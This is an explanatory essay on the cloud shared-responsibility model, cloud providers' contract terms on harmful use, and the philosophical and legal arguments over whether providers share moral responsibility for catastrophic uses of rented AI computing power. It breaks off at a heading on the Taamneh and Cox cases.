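# The cloud shared-responsibility model and moral responsibility for what customers do with rented computing power

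## What the shared-responsibility model divides

The shared-responsibility model is the cloud industry's standard account of who must do what to keep rented computers secure. The provider, which rents out the computing power, must secure its data centres, its machines and the software that divides those machines among customers. The customer, a person or organisation, must secure the programs and data it puts on them. Providers drew this line to deal with hackers and careless configuration. People disagree on the separate question of whether it can also settle who is morally responsible when a customer uses rented machines to cause a catastrophe.

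### Renting computing power

Cloud computing lets a business rent computers instead of buying, housing and maintaining them. The provider owns large buildings full of machines, and customers use them over the internet, pay for what they use and give them back when they have finished. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several features of cloud computing, two of which matter for questions of responsibility. The first is self-service, which means a customer can order machines automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider. The second is metering, which means the provider's systems measure how much processing, storage and network traffic each customer uses. A provider can therefore have an exact record of how much a customer computed without ever having asked what it was for.

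Providers often use software called a hypervisor to split one physical computer among several customers. Each share behaves like a separate computer, called a virtual machine. The customer runs its own operating system (the guest operating system) and whatever programs it likes on the virtual machine. The programs and data a customer runs on rented machines are its workload, which may be a payroll system, a video game or the training of an AI model.

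### Security "of" the cloud and security "in" the cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says in its *Shared Responsibility Model* that AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS's share covers the hardware, software, networking and buildings that run its services. The customer's share depends on what the customer rents. A customer who rents plain virtual machines must manage the guest operating system and its security patches, any software the customer installs, and the settings of the firewall that AWS supplies with each machine.

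AWS then sorts safeguards, or controls, into three kinds. Customers *inherit* the physical and environmental protection of the data centre entirely from AWS. For *shared* controls, AWS and the customer do the same kind of work on different layers. For instance, AWS fixes flaws in its infrastructure while customers patch their own operating systems and applications, and each trains its own employees. *Customer-specific* controls depend on the application, as when a customer has to keep certain data inside a particular security zone.

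The word "shared" is slightly misleading, and "divided" would be more accurate. Two parents who share responsibility for a child each answer for the whole child, but under the AWS model each party answers only for its own layer, even for "shared" controls.

### How the line moves

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of bare virtual machines or chips, leaves the customer with the most work. With platform as a service, the provider also runs the operating system and the tools on which the customer builds an application. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), the customer is then responsible for configuring the service properly, writing secure code, reviewing the data and restricting network access. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as web-based email, and manages little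 more than its settings, access rules and data.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2009), an industry body, stated the general rule that the lower the provider's responsibility stops in the stack of hardware and software, the more the customer must secure. It contrasted AWS's virtual machines, where the provider's duty ended at the hypervisor, with Salesforce's sales software, where the provider also had to secure the application and the data.

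The division of responsibility varies even among one provider's services. AWS's *Shared responsibility* distinguishes managed services that run on machines dedicated to one customer from those that many customers use at once. For a dedicated managed database, AWS finds the flaw and writes and tests the patch, but the customer chooses the maintenance window in which to apply it. For S3, its mass storage service, AWS applies the patch and the customer doesn't have to do anything.

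Some duties stay with the same party whichever service the customer uses. Microsoft tells customers that they are always responsible for their data, their accounts, the devices that connect to the service and managing access. Google Cloud always makes customers responsible for their data and access policies, and takes responsibility for the underlying network and infrastructure itself.

All these variations follow the principle that whoever controls a component is responsible for securing it. This is sensible, because AWS cannot readily patch an operating system that only the customer administers, and the customer cannot guard a data centre whose location AWS does not publicise. But deciding what the whole system is for is different from controlling a component, and no layer in the model corresponds to it. The customer makes that decision at every level of service, though a finished program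 leaves the customer much less choice than a bare machine does.

### Where the model came from

Shared responsibility arose from doubts about whether the cloud was secure, according to a Google Cloud blog post, *It’s time for ‘shared responsibility’ to evolve. Here’s why*. Businesses that had kept their data on their own premises wanted to know who would protect it on someone else's. By 2009 the Cloud Security Alliance had described AWS's responsibility as ending at the hypervisor. "Everything from the hypervisor down is my problem," C.J. Moses, AWS's deputy security chief, told a Washington audience in October 2011, according to Route Fifty's *How NASA lab, Amazon share security responsibilities in the cloud* (2011). An architect from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran Mars rover software on AWS, agreed that the laboratory was responsible for everything above the hypervisor.

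The following year Moses's superior, Stephen Schmidt, described the same division to an Australian audience, with AWS securing everything from the hypervisor "down to the concrete of the data center". SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Web Services Security Chief Explains The Shared Responsibility of Public Cloud* (2012) added its own comment that the worst case for Schmidt's office was a customer who blamed it for the customer's own security practices. If that is right, then from early on the model both divided the work between provider and customer and settled in advance who could complain to whom.

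Other large providers published their own versions, and in March 2024 the NSA urged organisations to uphold the model. The agency was concerned that customers assume the provider is protecting things that it is not. It warned that cloud platforms "do what they're told" by customers, with no human oversight on the provider's side. There is some evidence of this confusion. *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services* (Sisodia and Khan, 2022) cites a 2020 survey by Oracle and KPMG in which only 18 percent of respondents fully understood their own responsibilities for every type of cloud service. Google's answer to such confusion is a closer partnership with customers, which it calls "shared fate".

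Newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips have also adopted the doctrine. CoreWeave, one of the best known, divides responsibility between itself and its clients in its *Shared Responsibility Model*. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which the chip maker wrote for its partner cloud companies, names three parties instead of two: the data centre's operator, the tenant who builds an application there, and the application's end user.

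### A thousand chips for a month

Suppose a firm wants 1,000 AI chips for a month to train a model. AWS rents such chips in reservations called Capacity Blocks. One block holds up to 64 machines with 512 graphics chips in total, or eight per machine, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024). The firm therefore needs 125 machines, which requires two blocks. This is well within the limits in AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, which allow a customer 256 machines across several blocks and reservations of up to 182 days. Reservations longer than two weeks come in multiples of seven days, so the firm would book 28 days.

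The cost depends on the chip. Before a price revision due in October 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed one recent Nvidia chip, which AWS rents in sets of 72, at $10.58 per chip per hour. At that rate, renting a thousand chips for 28 days would cost about $7.1 million, payable in advance. That is a large sum for a private person, but a well-funded company could easily afford it.

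The duties then fall out as follows.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the building | AWS | The firm inherits this protection whole |
| Patch the host system and the hypervisor | AWS | The firm has no access to this layer |
| Keep the firm's machines apart from other customers' | AWS | One tenant must not be able to reach another's work |
| Patch the guest operating system and the training software | The firm | AWS patches only its own layer |
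| Set the firewall | The firm | AWS supplies the firewall; the firm decides what traffic may pass |
| Look after the data | The firm | The data sit on AWS's equipment, but the firm decides on encryption and on who may read them |
| Train staff | Each party | AWS trains its employees, the firm its own |
| See that the workload harms nobody | No entry | |

The table would look slightly different for another provider, such as CoreWeave. On its managed service, CoreWeave prepares updates to the chips' driver software, and the customer's settings determine when they take effect. CoreWeave also runs the storage systems, but the customer manages the data in them, including backups. Such differences shift tasks from one party to the other but don't change the last row.

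That row is empty because every item on AWS's list concerns protecting systems and data from someone who might attack or damage them. Protecting other people from the workload is a separate task, and the first can succeed completely even if the second fails. A firm that patches promptly, encrypts everything and locks down its firewall has met all its responsibilities under the model, whether it is training a translation program or something that will help to kill people. Good security would make the latter harder for anyone else to notice.

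CoreWeave's model comes closest to covering how customers use the computing power they rent. Its current version places "Legal, Acceptable Use, Privacy Policy Requirements" in the customer's layer. (An acceptable-use policy is the part of a cloud contract that lists forbidden uses and lets the provider suspend an account.) Nvidia similarly makes tenants responsible for complying with relevant laws. These entries touch on use, but they only require the customer to obey rules that come from elsewhere. They don't specify who checks compliance or who answers to the victims if the customer disobeys.

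The model also doesn't require the provider to find out how customers use its services. In a white paper on risk and compliance, AWS wrote that customers "don't communicate their use and configurations to AWS", while AWS tells customers about its own security. Under the NSA guidance, providers are not even responsible for detecting when someone exploits cloud resources because of a customer's mistake. If a thief got into the firm's thousand chips through a weak password, the firm would be responsible for noticing.

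The model does take some account of people outside the contract, however. Google Cloud's account explains how provider and customer split the work that the payment-card industry's security standard and US health-privacy law require. Cardholders and patients have no contract with the provider or the customer, yet someone can harm them through a workload. The division covers their interests because a standard or statute first created duties to protect them, and the parties then had to decide who would carry out those duties. No comparable standard or statute has yet given the parties a duty to divide for ensuring that a workload harms nobody.

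The models that major providers publish also give governments no clear role, even in responding to attacks by hostile states, according to a review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. *Dividing Responsibility Among Stakeholders* also reports that most of the models cover only cybersecurity controls and that very few deal with matters such as disaster recovery. Carnegie was concerned with keeping cloud services safe and running, so its finding about governments is not direct evidence about dangerous workloads. Still, the omission is relevant because a public authority is the body one would most expect to act on behalf of outsiders.

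### Three things "responsible" can mean

Much of the argument over providers depends on an ambiguity in the word "responsible", which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart analyzed in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). We may call a sea captain responsible for the safety of the ship, meaning that safety is the captain's job, and also responsible for its loss, meaning that the captain caused the loss or is to blame for it. Hart distinguished four senses. Role-responsibility attaches to a job or an assigned task. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Liability-responsibility, which can be legal or moral, means being properly subject to punishment, payment or blame. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what one ought to do and to act on it.

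For rented computing power the useful distinctions are these:

- **Task responsibility** is having a job to do, such as patching a server, because a role or agreement assigns it. It corresponds to Hart's role-responsibility.
- **Moral accountability** is being open to justified blame, or owing an answer, for a harm.
- **Legal liability** is being bound by law to pay for a harm or to suffer punishment for it.

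The shared-responsibility model assigns role-responsibility. It closely matches Hart's example, in which two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Their agreement settles which friend has failed if they run out of bread, but not who must answer for the damage if their campfire burns down somebody's barn.

AWS has stated explicitly that the model does not determine legal liability. *Overview of Security Processes* (2016), an AWS white paper that includes the model, opens with a notice that AWS's liabilities to its customers depend on its agreements with them, and that the paper is not part of those agreements. As the notice is worded, the agreements concern liabilities to customers. The general law determines what AWS might owe to anyone else.

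The industry's language is looser on moral accountability. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote in 2009 that one can transfer responsibility "but not necessarily accountability", referring to a customer who hands security work to a provider and must still answer for its own data. There is no obvious reason the principle should apply only to customers. If customers stay accountable for tasks they pass to providers, anyone who claims that providers aren't accountable for tasks they leave to customers needs to show why. The NSA calls both parties "accountable for securing cloud environments", which uses the stronger word but only about security.

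The division of tasks still matters morally. When someone neglects an assigned job, the blame for what follows often falls on them and not on those who reasonably relied on them to do it. If AWS left the data centre unlocked and an intruder stole a dangerous AI model, the shared-responsibility model would be a good guide to who was to blame. But it is doubtful that a provider has nothing to answer for just because it was assigned no task. That follows only if the list of tasks was complete, or if the parties who drew it up were entitled to leave things off.

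### Catastrophic use

The step matters most where the harm is greatest. A use of rented computing power is catastrophic if, intentionally or not, it causes mass death or damage far beyond what the customer could repair or pay for.

A customer may cause mass deaths with rented computing power, either deliberately or by accident. In a deliberate case, a small group rents chips under the name of a drug-discovery company, uses them to design a more transmissible virus, and releases it. In an accidental case, a respectable firm runs thousands of software agents on rented machines to test its own network for weaknesses, but a set-up error lets the agents reach the control systems of a regional electricity grid. They shut the grid down in midwinter, and thousands of people die before engineers restore the supply. In both cases AWS may have guarded its buildings and patched its hypervisor without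 fault, and the people killed had no say in how security duties were divided between AWS and the customer. In the first case, the customer may also have met every security duty assigned to it.

There are three main views about who is responsible for such a harm. The first is that only the customer is responsible for how the computing power is used, because only the customer decides what to run. The second is that a contract between provider and customer cannot settle what either owes to outsiders, so a provider may be morally accountable for a harm even if its published model makes the customer entirely responsible. The third is that the law should give providers their own duties, such as checking who their largest customers are, instead of leaving the matter to contracts and conscience.

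## What cloud contracts say about harmful use

Contracts between cloud providers and customers cover harmful use, which the shared-responsibility model does not. Providers forbid certain uses, reserve the power to cut off customers who break the rules, and make customers cover the cost if someone sues. AWS and Google Cloud publish very similar terms for customers who sign up online.

The AWS Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated on 1 June 2026, makes customers responsible for their content and requires them to ensure that neither they nor their end users (the people who use what the customer has built) break AWS's policies or the law. Customers are responsible even for activity they did not authorise, so the firm with a thousand chips would be responsible to AWS for whatever a thief ran on its account, except to the extent that AWS's breach of the agreement had caused it.

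### Forbidden uses

The AWS Acceptable Use Policy (July 2021) applies to all AWS services and would fit on one page. Customers may not use the services to break the law, commit fraud, violate other people's rights, encourage violence or terrorism, promote the sexual abuse of children, breach the security of any network or computer, or send spam. As of October 2026, Google Cloud's policy prohibits much of the same conduct and also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

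Neither policy mentions pathogens or the training of dangerous AI models, and Google's refers to weapons only in a passage about its mapping service. Both companies are more specific about cryptocurrency mining. AWS (2026) bans it outright in its Service Terms of May 2026. Google Cloud's Terms of Service, from the second half of 2025, require customers to get written approval first. Google therefore already requires advance permission for one kind of workload, although customers could use rented chips for more dangerous things than mining.

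The general wording still covers deliberate harm. The small group that designs a virus under the name of a drug-discovery company would break the ban on illegal activity. If it lied about its work to get more machines, it would also break AWS's Service Terms, which require customers to give accurate information when they ask for higher usage limits.

The policies are harder to apply to accidents, because they mostly list purposes for which a customer may not use the service. The firm whose agents shut down the electricity grid was only trying to test its own network. AWS could say that the firm broke the rules once its agents entered the grid's control systems, because the policy protects the security of any network. Until then the firm had done nothing forbidden, so AWS had no violation to stop.

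Many of these rules protect outsiders, but the customer makes its promise to the provider. The AWS agreement gives no rights to anyone who isn't a party to it, except under the indemnities clause, which mainly benefits AWS's own affiliates, licensors and staff. If the firm breaks the policy, AWS can claim breach of contract, but the families of people who died when the grid failed cannot, though they may have a claim on other grounds.

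### Investigation and suspension

AWS "may investigate any suspected violation" of its policy and remove or disable anything that breaks it. Google reserves a similar right, which may include reviewing a customer's applications and data. AWS, by contrast, promises not to access customers' content unless it needs to do so to provide the services or obey the law, which leaves room for argument about how far an investigation could go. But the Service Terms require customers to supply information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check their compliance, so AWS can ask what the firm is doing with a thousand chips.

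AWS may suspend a customer immediately, on giving notice, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party" or could expose AWS or a third party to legal liability. The contract therefore lets AWS act on risks to third parties, but gives those parties no right to demand that it act. AWS normally gives customers two business days to remove forbidden content, but it can act without warning if the content is illegal. It can end the agreement immediately to comply with the law or a government request, or for any reason with 30 days' notice.

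If Google becomes aware of a violation, it "will notify" the customer and ask for a correction. It makes this promise to the customer, not to anyone in danger. If the customer doesn't correct the violation within 24 hours, Google "may" suspend the service. It can also suspend the service immediately if it reasonably believes it needs to do so to protect its services.

Both companies demand more of their customers in policing harmful use than they promise to do themselves. A customer who learns that an end user has broken the AWS agreement must "immediately suspend" that user's access, whereas AWS itself only "may" suspend. Google requires customers whose main business is hosting other people's content to publish rules, accept complaints and deal with them promptly. It added terms on enforcing the policy in February 2023, according to its change log (Google Cloud, 2026).

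The exception is copyright, where AWS and Google both commit to terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Google says it does this to keep its "safe harbor" under US law, which protects it from liability for what its users copy.

### Indemnities and liability caps

The AWS agreement includes an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The customer must defend AWS against third-party claims about the customer's use of the services and pay any resulting losses. The customer must also reimburse AWS for its lawyers' fees and for the time its employees spend answering subpoenas connected with such claims.

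As worded, the general rule has no exception for losses that AWS helped to cause, though it applies only as far as the law permits. Customers in the European Union don't have to indemnify AWS for losses caused by AWS's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and some small businesses and consumers in Australia have a similar exception. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026), a log of its revisions, dates the latest changes to the EU terms on indemnity and liability to September 2025.

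Google's customers must also indemnify the company. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks online contracts and summarises them by machine, customers must defend Google against claims arising from their data, their applications or their breaches of the acceptable-use policy. ConductAtlas dates Google's latest terms to 12 October 2026 and reports that the revision extended both the restrictions on use and the indemnity to AI agents.

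An indemnity of this kind settles who pays in the end, and it makes sense only if an outsider might sue the provider. It also covers the cost of defeating hopeless claims, so AWS isn't conceding that a claim would succeed. But the indemnity shows that AWS doesn't expect its contract with the customer to keep outsiders from suing. It protects AWS only to the extent that the customer can pay.

The liability cap limits what AWS and the customer can owe each other to what the customer paid, in the previous 12 months, for the services that gave rise to the liability. For the firm with a thousand chips, that might be the $7.1 million it paid for them. The cap doesn't apply to the indemnity, so the customer's promise to cover claims by outsiders has no contractual limit. The cap also doesn't purport to limit what a court could order AWS to pay an outsider. Google's terms also cap liability, in a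 clause last revised in October 2025.

### Safety-critical uses and AI rules

AWS and Google both try to keep their services out of situations where a failure could kill someone. AWS warns that its AI services "are not intended for use" in hazardous environments or critical systems where they could lead to death, serious injury or damage. Customers who ignore the warning are responsible for any resulting liability. Google goes further and forbids customers to use its services for "High Risk Activities", which in such contracts usually means uses where a failure could kill or injure people.

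AWS also has a Responsible AI Policy. The January 2025 version forbids customers to use AWS's AI services to harm people, to get around safety filters, or to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control (AWS, 2025). Customers who use AI for decisions that affect people's health, safety or basic rights must assess the risks and arrange human oversight. They must also tell AWS about their intended uses if asked. The policy makes customers and their end users responsible for "all decisions made, advice given, actions taken, and failures to take action". This is the broadest statement of customer responsibility in AWS's terms. The policy doesn't limit that responsibility to claims between the parties, but it can only bind people who have accepted it.

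The AI policy covers AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models that it hosts. On a natural reading, neither this policy nor the automated abuse detection that AWS may run on Bedrock, its managed model service, covers a customer who rents only chips and trains its own model. So the most detailed rules apply to ready-made models, whose developers may already have built in safeguards, while a customer who trains an entirely new model is bound only by the general policy.

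The table compares the main clauses, with the date of each version.

| Clause | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Illegal activity, encouraging violence, breaching any network's security (July 2021) | Illegal activity, including terrorism and violence that can cause death (as of October 2026) |
| Investigation | "may investigate" (July 2021) | "reserves the right to investigate" (second half of 2025) |
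| Suspension | "may suspend", immediately on notice (June 2026) | "may Suspend", usually after 24 hours (second half of 2025) |
| Indemnity | Customer covers claims about its use (June 2026) | Customer covers claims about its data, applications and policy breaches (October 2026) |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months (June 2026) | Limit on the amount (revised October 2025) |
| Safety-critical use | AI services "not intended" for it (May 2026) | Forbidden as "High Risk Activities" (second half of 2025) |
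| AI rules | Separate policy for AI services (January 2025) | General policy applies to AI agents (as of October 2026) |

### Does a reserved power create a duty?

AWS forbids customers to use its machines for any illegal activity, and it can demand information, suspend an account immediately and end the contract. It claims some authority over what customers do, but it never promises to use that authority. The argument from reserved powers is that such a provider can't also maintain that use is entirely the customer's business, because it has already decided which uses are unacceptable and kept the means to stop them.

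If AWS learns that a customer is designing a virus, it can't claim that it has no right to interfere, because the customer agreed to that in the contract. It would also struggle to claim that nobody could have expected rented machines to play a part in killing people, since its own terms address violence, weapons and fatal failures.

Providers can reply that a reserved power is not a commitment on which other people may rely. A landlord whose lease forbids tenants to store explosives and allows inspections has not promised the neighbours to inspect every flat, and may simply want to protect the building. Providers have similar reasons for their terms, such as keeping their networks running and avoiding lawsuits. The AWS agreement supports this reply. It gives AWS options, denies rights to outsiders, and lets AWS enforce a term later if it chooses not to enforce it now.

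Providers also have a practical argument against a duty to use every power they reserve. They could escape such a duty by reserving fewer powers, which would make outsiders less safe. This worry is easy to exaggerate, however, because no large provider could do without the power to remove spammers and hackers from its network.

The providers' reply is a good answer to the claim that they promised to police their customers, but a weaker answer to complaints that don't depend on a promise. If a landlord sees crates of dynamite in the hallway and does nothing, the neighbours will complain that the landlord knew about the danger and had the right to remove it, even if the landlord never promised them anything. A cloud contract gives the provider a similar right but doesn't tell it what customers are doing, and the comparison fails if the provider doesn't know.

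AWS has gone further in public than it does in its contracts. In 2021, after the *Washington Post* found an Islamic State propaganda site on AWS's servers, the company said that when it receives reports of possible violations "we act quickly to investigate", according to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*. This is closer to a commitment because AWS was speaking to the public. A scientist who reported a suspicious workload through AWS's abuse form, and didn't call the police because they trusted AWS to deal with it, could fairly say that AWS had invited that trust. But the statement covers only reported violations, so it doesn't commit AWS to looking for dangerous workloads itself.

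### Agreements with large AI developers

The published terms may not apply to the customers who rent the most computing power, because large AI developers negotiate their own. Google's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed an offline version, and AWS's Service Terms also allow for customers with a different agreement.

Cloud contracts sometimes become public through securities filings. One company attached an AWS Customer Agreement to a 2017 filing, and it allowed AWS to process certain data about the account to investigate fraud, abuse or violations. But this was a version of AWS's general agreement, so it shows little about what a leading AI developer could negotiate.

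Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its prospectus public in October 2026 as it prepared to sell shares. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of that will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and Anthropic owes much of the total even if its customers use its models very little.

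These figures don't show which uses the suppliers forbid, or when they may suspend Anthropic or end the contract. The standard terms are a poor guide to this. A company would be unlikely to commit such sums to a supplier that could end the contract on 30 days' notice, as AWS can under its public agreement, so Anthropic may well have negotiated stronger protection. Even a provider with a clear right to suspend such a customer would have to weigh the danger from the customer's use against a dispute over many billions of dollars.

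## The view that the customer alone answers for use

On the first view, a provider that has kept its machines secure is not to blame when a customer uses them to kill people. It would share the blame only if it took part, for instance by helping the group behind the sham drug-discovery company design its virus.

Few people have defended this view specifically for catastrophes. Its best-known defenders are infrastructure companies and civil-liberties groups that were arguing about online speech, so their reasons need some adapting before they apply to renting out a thousand AI chips.

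### Control of the workload

The shared-responsibility model gives each security duty to whoever controls the component, and defenders of this view extend that principle to use. The customer picks the program, supplies the data, decides when to start and is often the only party that knows what the work is for. On this view, the customer is like a man who rents a van with working brakes and drives it into a crowd. We would blame the rental company if the brakes had failed, but we blame the man here because he decided where to steer.

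The comparison is persuasive about the driver but does less to clear everyone else, because one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. The legal philosopher Michael Moore writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* that when several wrongdoers together cause one harm, Anglo-American law commonly holds each of them liable for all of it. The legal scholar Tony Honoré writes in the encyclopedia's 2005 entry on the subject that the law often holds people responsible for helping others to do harm, permitting it or giving them the opportunity, even where we wouldn't say that they caused the other person to act.

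A cloud provider also keeps more control than a van rental company, since it can remotely shut down a customer's machines while they are running. Defenders can answer that being able to switch something off isn't the same as controlling how people use it. An electricity company could cut off any murderer in its area, and nobody thinks it shares responsibility for the murders. That seems right, but largely because the company doesn't know which of its customers are murderers. If it knew and did nothing, it would be like the landlord who saw dynamite in the hallway. The argument from control therefore depends on an assumption about what the provider knows.

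### Another person's free choice

Hart, who distinguished responsibility as a job from responsibility as blame, argued with Honoré in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of responsibility, provided that the second means to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting together. Lawyers call this a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains that the principle comes from the idea that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be someone else's doing. Britain's House of Lords relied on the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a man had supplied a drug to an addict who injected himself and died. The court held that the supplier had not caused the death, because the addict had made his own informed decision.

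Honoré defends the principle by arguing that people need it to have a sense of who they are. Without some such limit, we would have to share our successes and failures with everyone who made them possible, and a student's exam result would belong equally to the parents, the teachers, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. Cloud providers advertise what customers achieve on their machines, but nobody would credit AWS with a drug that a customer discovered there. Providers can argue that, for the same reason, they shouldn't be blamed for a virus that a customer creates there.

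Some American courts have reached the same result for ordinary products. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, the buildings' owner sued a fertiliser manufacturer. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1999, finding that the manufacturer had no relevant duty and had not legally caused the damage. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) defend such limits against the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. As they read the *Restatement*, anyone whose conduct raises the risk that someone else will do wrong must take reasonable care, and a jury then divides the damages among those at fault. On that reading, a fertiliser company that knew about bombs and did nothing could owe money to every victim. They reply that courts sometimes hold a background actor liable, but only on a limited set of grounds.

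The fertiliser case supports providers, but less than it might seem to. The *Restatement* is a mainstream legal source, and it disagrees with the principle, so the principle is in dispute even among lawyers. Goldberg and Zipursky also say in their first footnote that their argument concerns liability in tort, and that moral duties to avoid enabling other people's wrongs are a separate question.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the principle itself. He saw nothing mysterious in causing another person's voluntary act, and argued that the more "expectable" the act is, the less it breaks the link to the person who acted earlier. *Novus Actus and Beyond*, which takes up this criticism, distinguishes two ways an act can be expectable. It may be the sort of thing people do, or the earlier party may have special information about this particular person.

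Feinberg's test favours the provider in most cases. Among a very large number of customers, a few will certainly send spam, but hardly any will try to design a virus, and renting someone a chip gives them no motive to do it. The decision comes almost entirely from the customer's own character and plans. But once a scientist reports to AWS that a particular customer is working on a pathogen, AWS has special information. If it then leaves the machines running, it can't treat the customer's next step as unexpected.

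The view faces a further difficulty that does not arise for fertiliser. Moore lists the conditions under which an intervening person breaks the causal chain, and one is that this person acts after the earlier party has acted. A fertiliser company has finished its part when the lorry leaves the factory, whereas AWS supplies computing power for as long as the group uses it. The group's choice does not break the chain, because AWS is still contributing when the group makes it. Defenders could reply that AWS acted only once, when it accepted the order, and afterwards merely failed to stop. This is a reasonable reply, since the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent harm. But AWS is selling the service by the hour, so it is odd to say that it merely failed to stop.

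The argument fails for accidents. On Moore's account, the intervening person must usually have acted intentionally, or sometimes recklessly, and negligence isn't enough. The firm whose software agents shut down the electricity grid was at worst careless. If nobody chose the deaths that resulted, no free choice came between the provider's actions and those deaths.

An unbroken causal chain doesn't by itself make the provider blameworthy, however. Honoré points out that causing harm isn't enough for legal responsibility, because the law must also treat the conduct as unlawful or as a source of liability. Morality is similar: we don't blame a person who caused a death without doing anything wrong. Defenders can therefore concede causation and argue that AWS did nothing wrong by renting machines to a respectable firm for a legitimate test. I think this is their better argument for accidents,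 but it now depends on how much care a provider ought to take, which is the question in dispute, rather than on the customer's choice.

### Confidentiality

Businesses put medical records, legal files and unreleased products on rented machines, and they expect the provider not to read them. AI developers have an especially strong expectation of privacy because Amazon and Google rent chips to them while building competing models. A provider that inspected a rival's training run would see its trade secrets. If customers are entitled to keep their work private, it seems unfair to blame the provider for not knowing what the work was.

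In *Protect the Stack*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union and more than fifty other organisations warn that some interventions, such as examining the contents of internet traffic, may damage everyone's privacy and security.

Although this is a good reason for providers not to read customers' files, it does little to justify not finding out who those customers are. A bank asks people who rent safe-deposit boxes for identification without looking in the boxes. AWS could likewise check that a drug-discovery company exists, employs some chemists and has a plausible use for a thousand chips without opening its files. Such checks concern the customer rather than the workload, so technical limits on inspection don't affect them.

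Defenders can reply that identity checks also invade privacy. A dissident may need to rent a server without giving a name to a company that a government can pressure. This objection is serious for small rentals but weak for someone who wants to spend $7.1 million in advance, and a provider could exempt everyone who rents less than some large amount.

Confidentiality also doesn't excuse AWS for ignoring a scientist who reported the virus, though it may explain why AWS didn't look for it. Doctors and lawyers take confidentiality at least as seriously as cloud companies do, and in many places they are allowed to break it to save a life.

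### Neutrality and the division of moral labour

When several people share the same vague duty, each may leave it to the others. The virus designers depended on a chip maker, an electricity company, a provider and the programmers whose free software they used. If all of these were supposed to worry about what the computing was for, perhaps none would worry very hard. A division of moral labour gives people different duties so that each knows what to attend to. Making the customer alone answer for use is about as clear a division as possible, and it leaves no doubt about whom to train, watch and punish.

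Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, defended a division of this kind in August 2022. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak wrote that "organizations closest to content are best at determining when the content is abusive". They argued that basic security services should be neutral between customers, as a fire department protects the homes of bad people and a telephone company doesn't cut off a bigot. They said that Cloudflare did not have the "political legitimacy" to decide what stays online by withdrawing such services, and that harmful content was a matter for legislatures.

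They also had some relevant experience. Cloudflare had dropped the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer in 2017 and the conspiracy forum 8chan in 2019. After each decision, it received far more demands from authoritarian governments to drop human-rights organisations, and the governments often quoted Cloudflare's own justification.

*Protect the Stack* extends the case for neutrality to AWS by name. Twitter can block a single post, but AWS can only refuse service to a whole site or account, which affects many people who have done nothing wrong. The statement also mentions that AWS blocked Iranian users because US sanctions were applied too broadly. In a separate 2022 article, EFF wrote that infrastructure providers are "rarely well-placed to evaluate" the harm that online actions cause, and that those without consistent answers should focus on providing reliable services.

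Cloudflare gave up its own neutrality within days. Early in September 2022 it dropped Kiwi Farms, a site whose users stalked and harassed people, citing an "immediate threat to human life", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune's *Anti-trans stalkers on harassment site Kiwi Farms got so bad* (2022). Critics had never accepted that continuing to serve the site was neutral. A company that keeps serving a site despite hard evidence of abuse has also made a choice, as Tech Policy Press' *Is a Tech Company Ever Neutral?* argues, and the abuse itself silences people.

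Kiwi Farms isn't necessarily a problem for defenders of this view. A rule can be worth having even if it has exceptions for emergencies, and *Protect the Stack* allows for "rare exceptions". Cloudflare said it received thousands of calls a day to drop customers, and neutrality may well be the best policy for nearly all of them. But a rule with an exception for threats to life doesn't help much with catastrophic uses, since they all threaten life.

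The neutrality argument also fits rented AI chips less well than it fits Cloudflare's security services. Prince and Starzak accepted "an obligation to restrict the content that we host ourselves", and a company that runs a customer's workload on its own machines is more like a host than a fire department. EFF has written that a business that isn't crucial to keeping a site online should not claim to be infrastructure. Renting out chips to train a model doesn't keep anyone online, and a firm that can't rent a thousand chips loses time and money but can still publish whatever it likes. Large providers also haven't been consistently neutral about speech, since AWS cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 and Parler in 2021.

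The argument from clarity is sound, but it doesn't show that the customer should hold every duty. A rule could just as clearly require the provider to check who its largest customers are and the customer to run its workload safely, and neither could then use the other as an excuse for neglecting its own duty. Giving every duty to the customer also means that when a customer uses rented computing power to design a dangerous virus, no one else is responsible for noticing the danger.

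Defenders of this view would say that dealing with misuse is a job for the police. Customers answer for what they do, public authorities investigate, and providers obey court orders. This arrangement is attractive because police and courts have the legitimacy that Cloudflare said it lacked. But the police need some reason to start investigating, and the provider may be the only party besides the customer that has seen anything odd.

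### *Taamneh* and *Cox*

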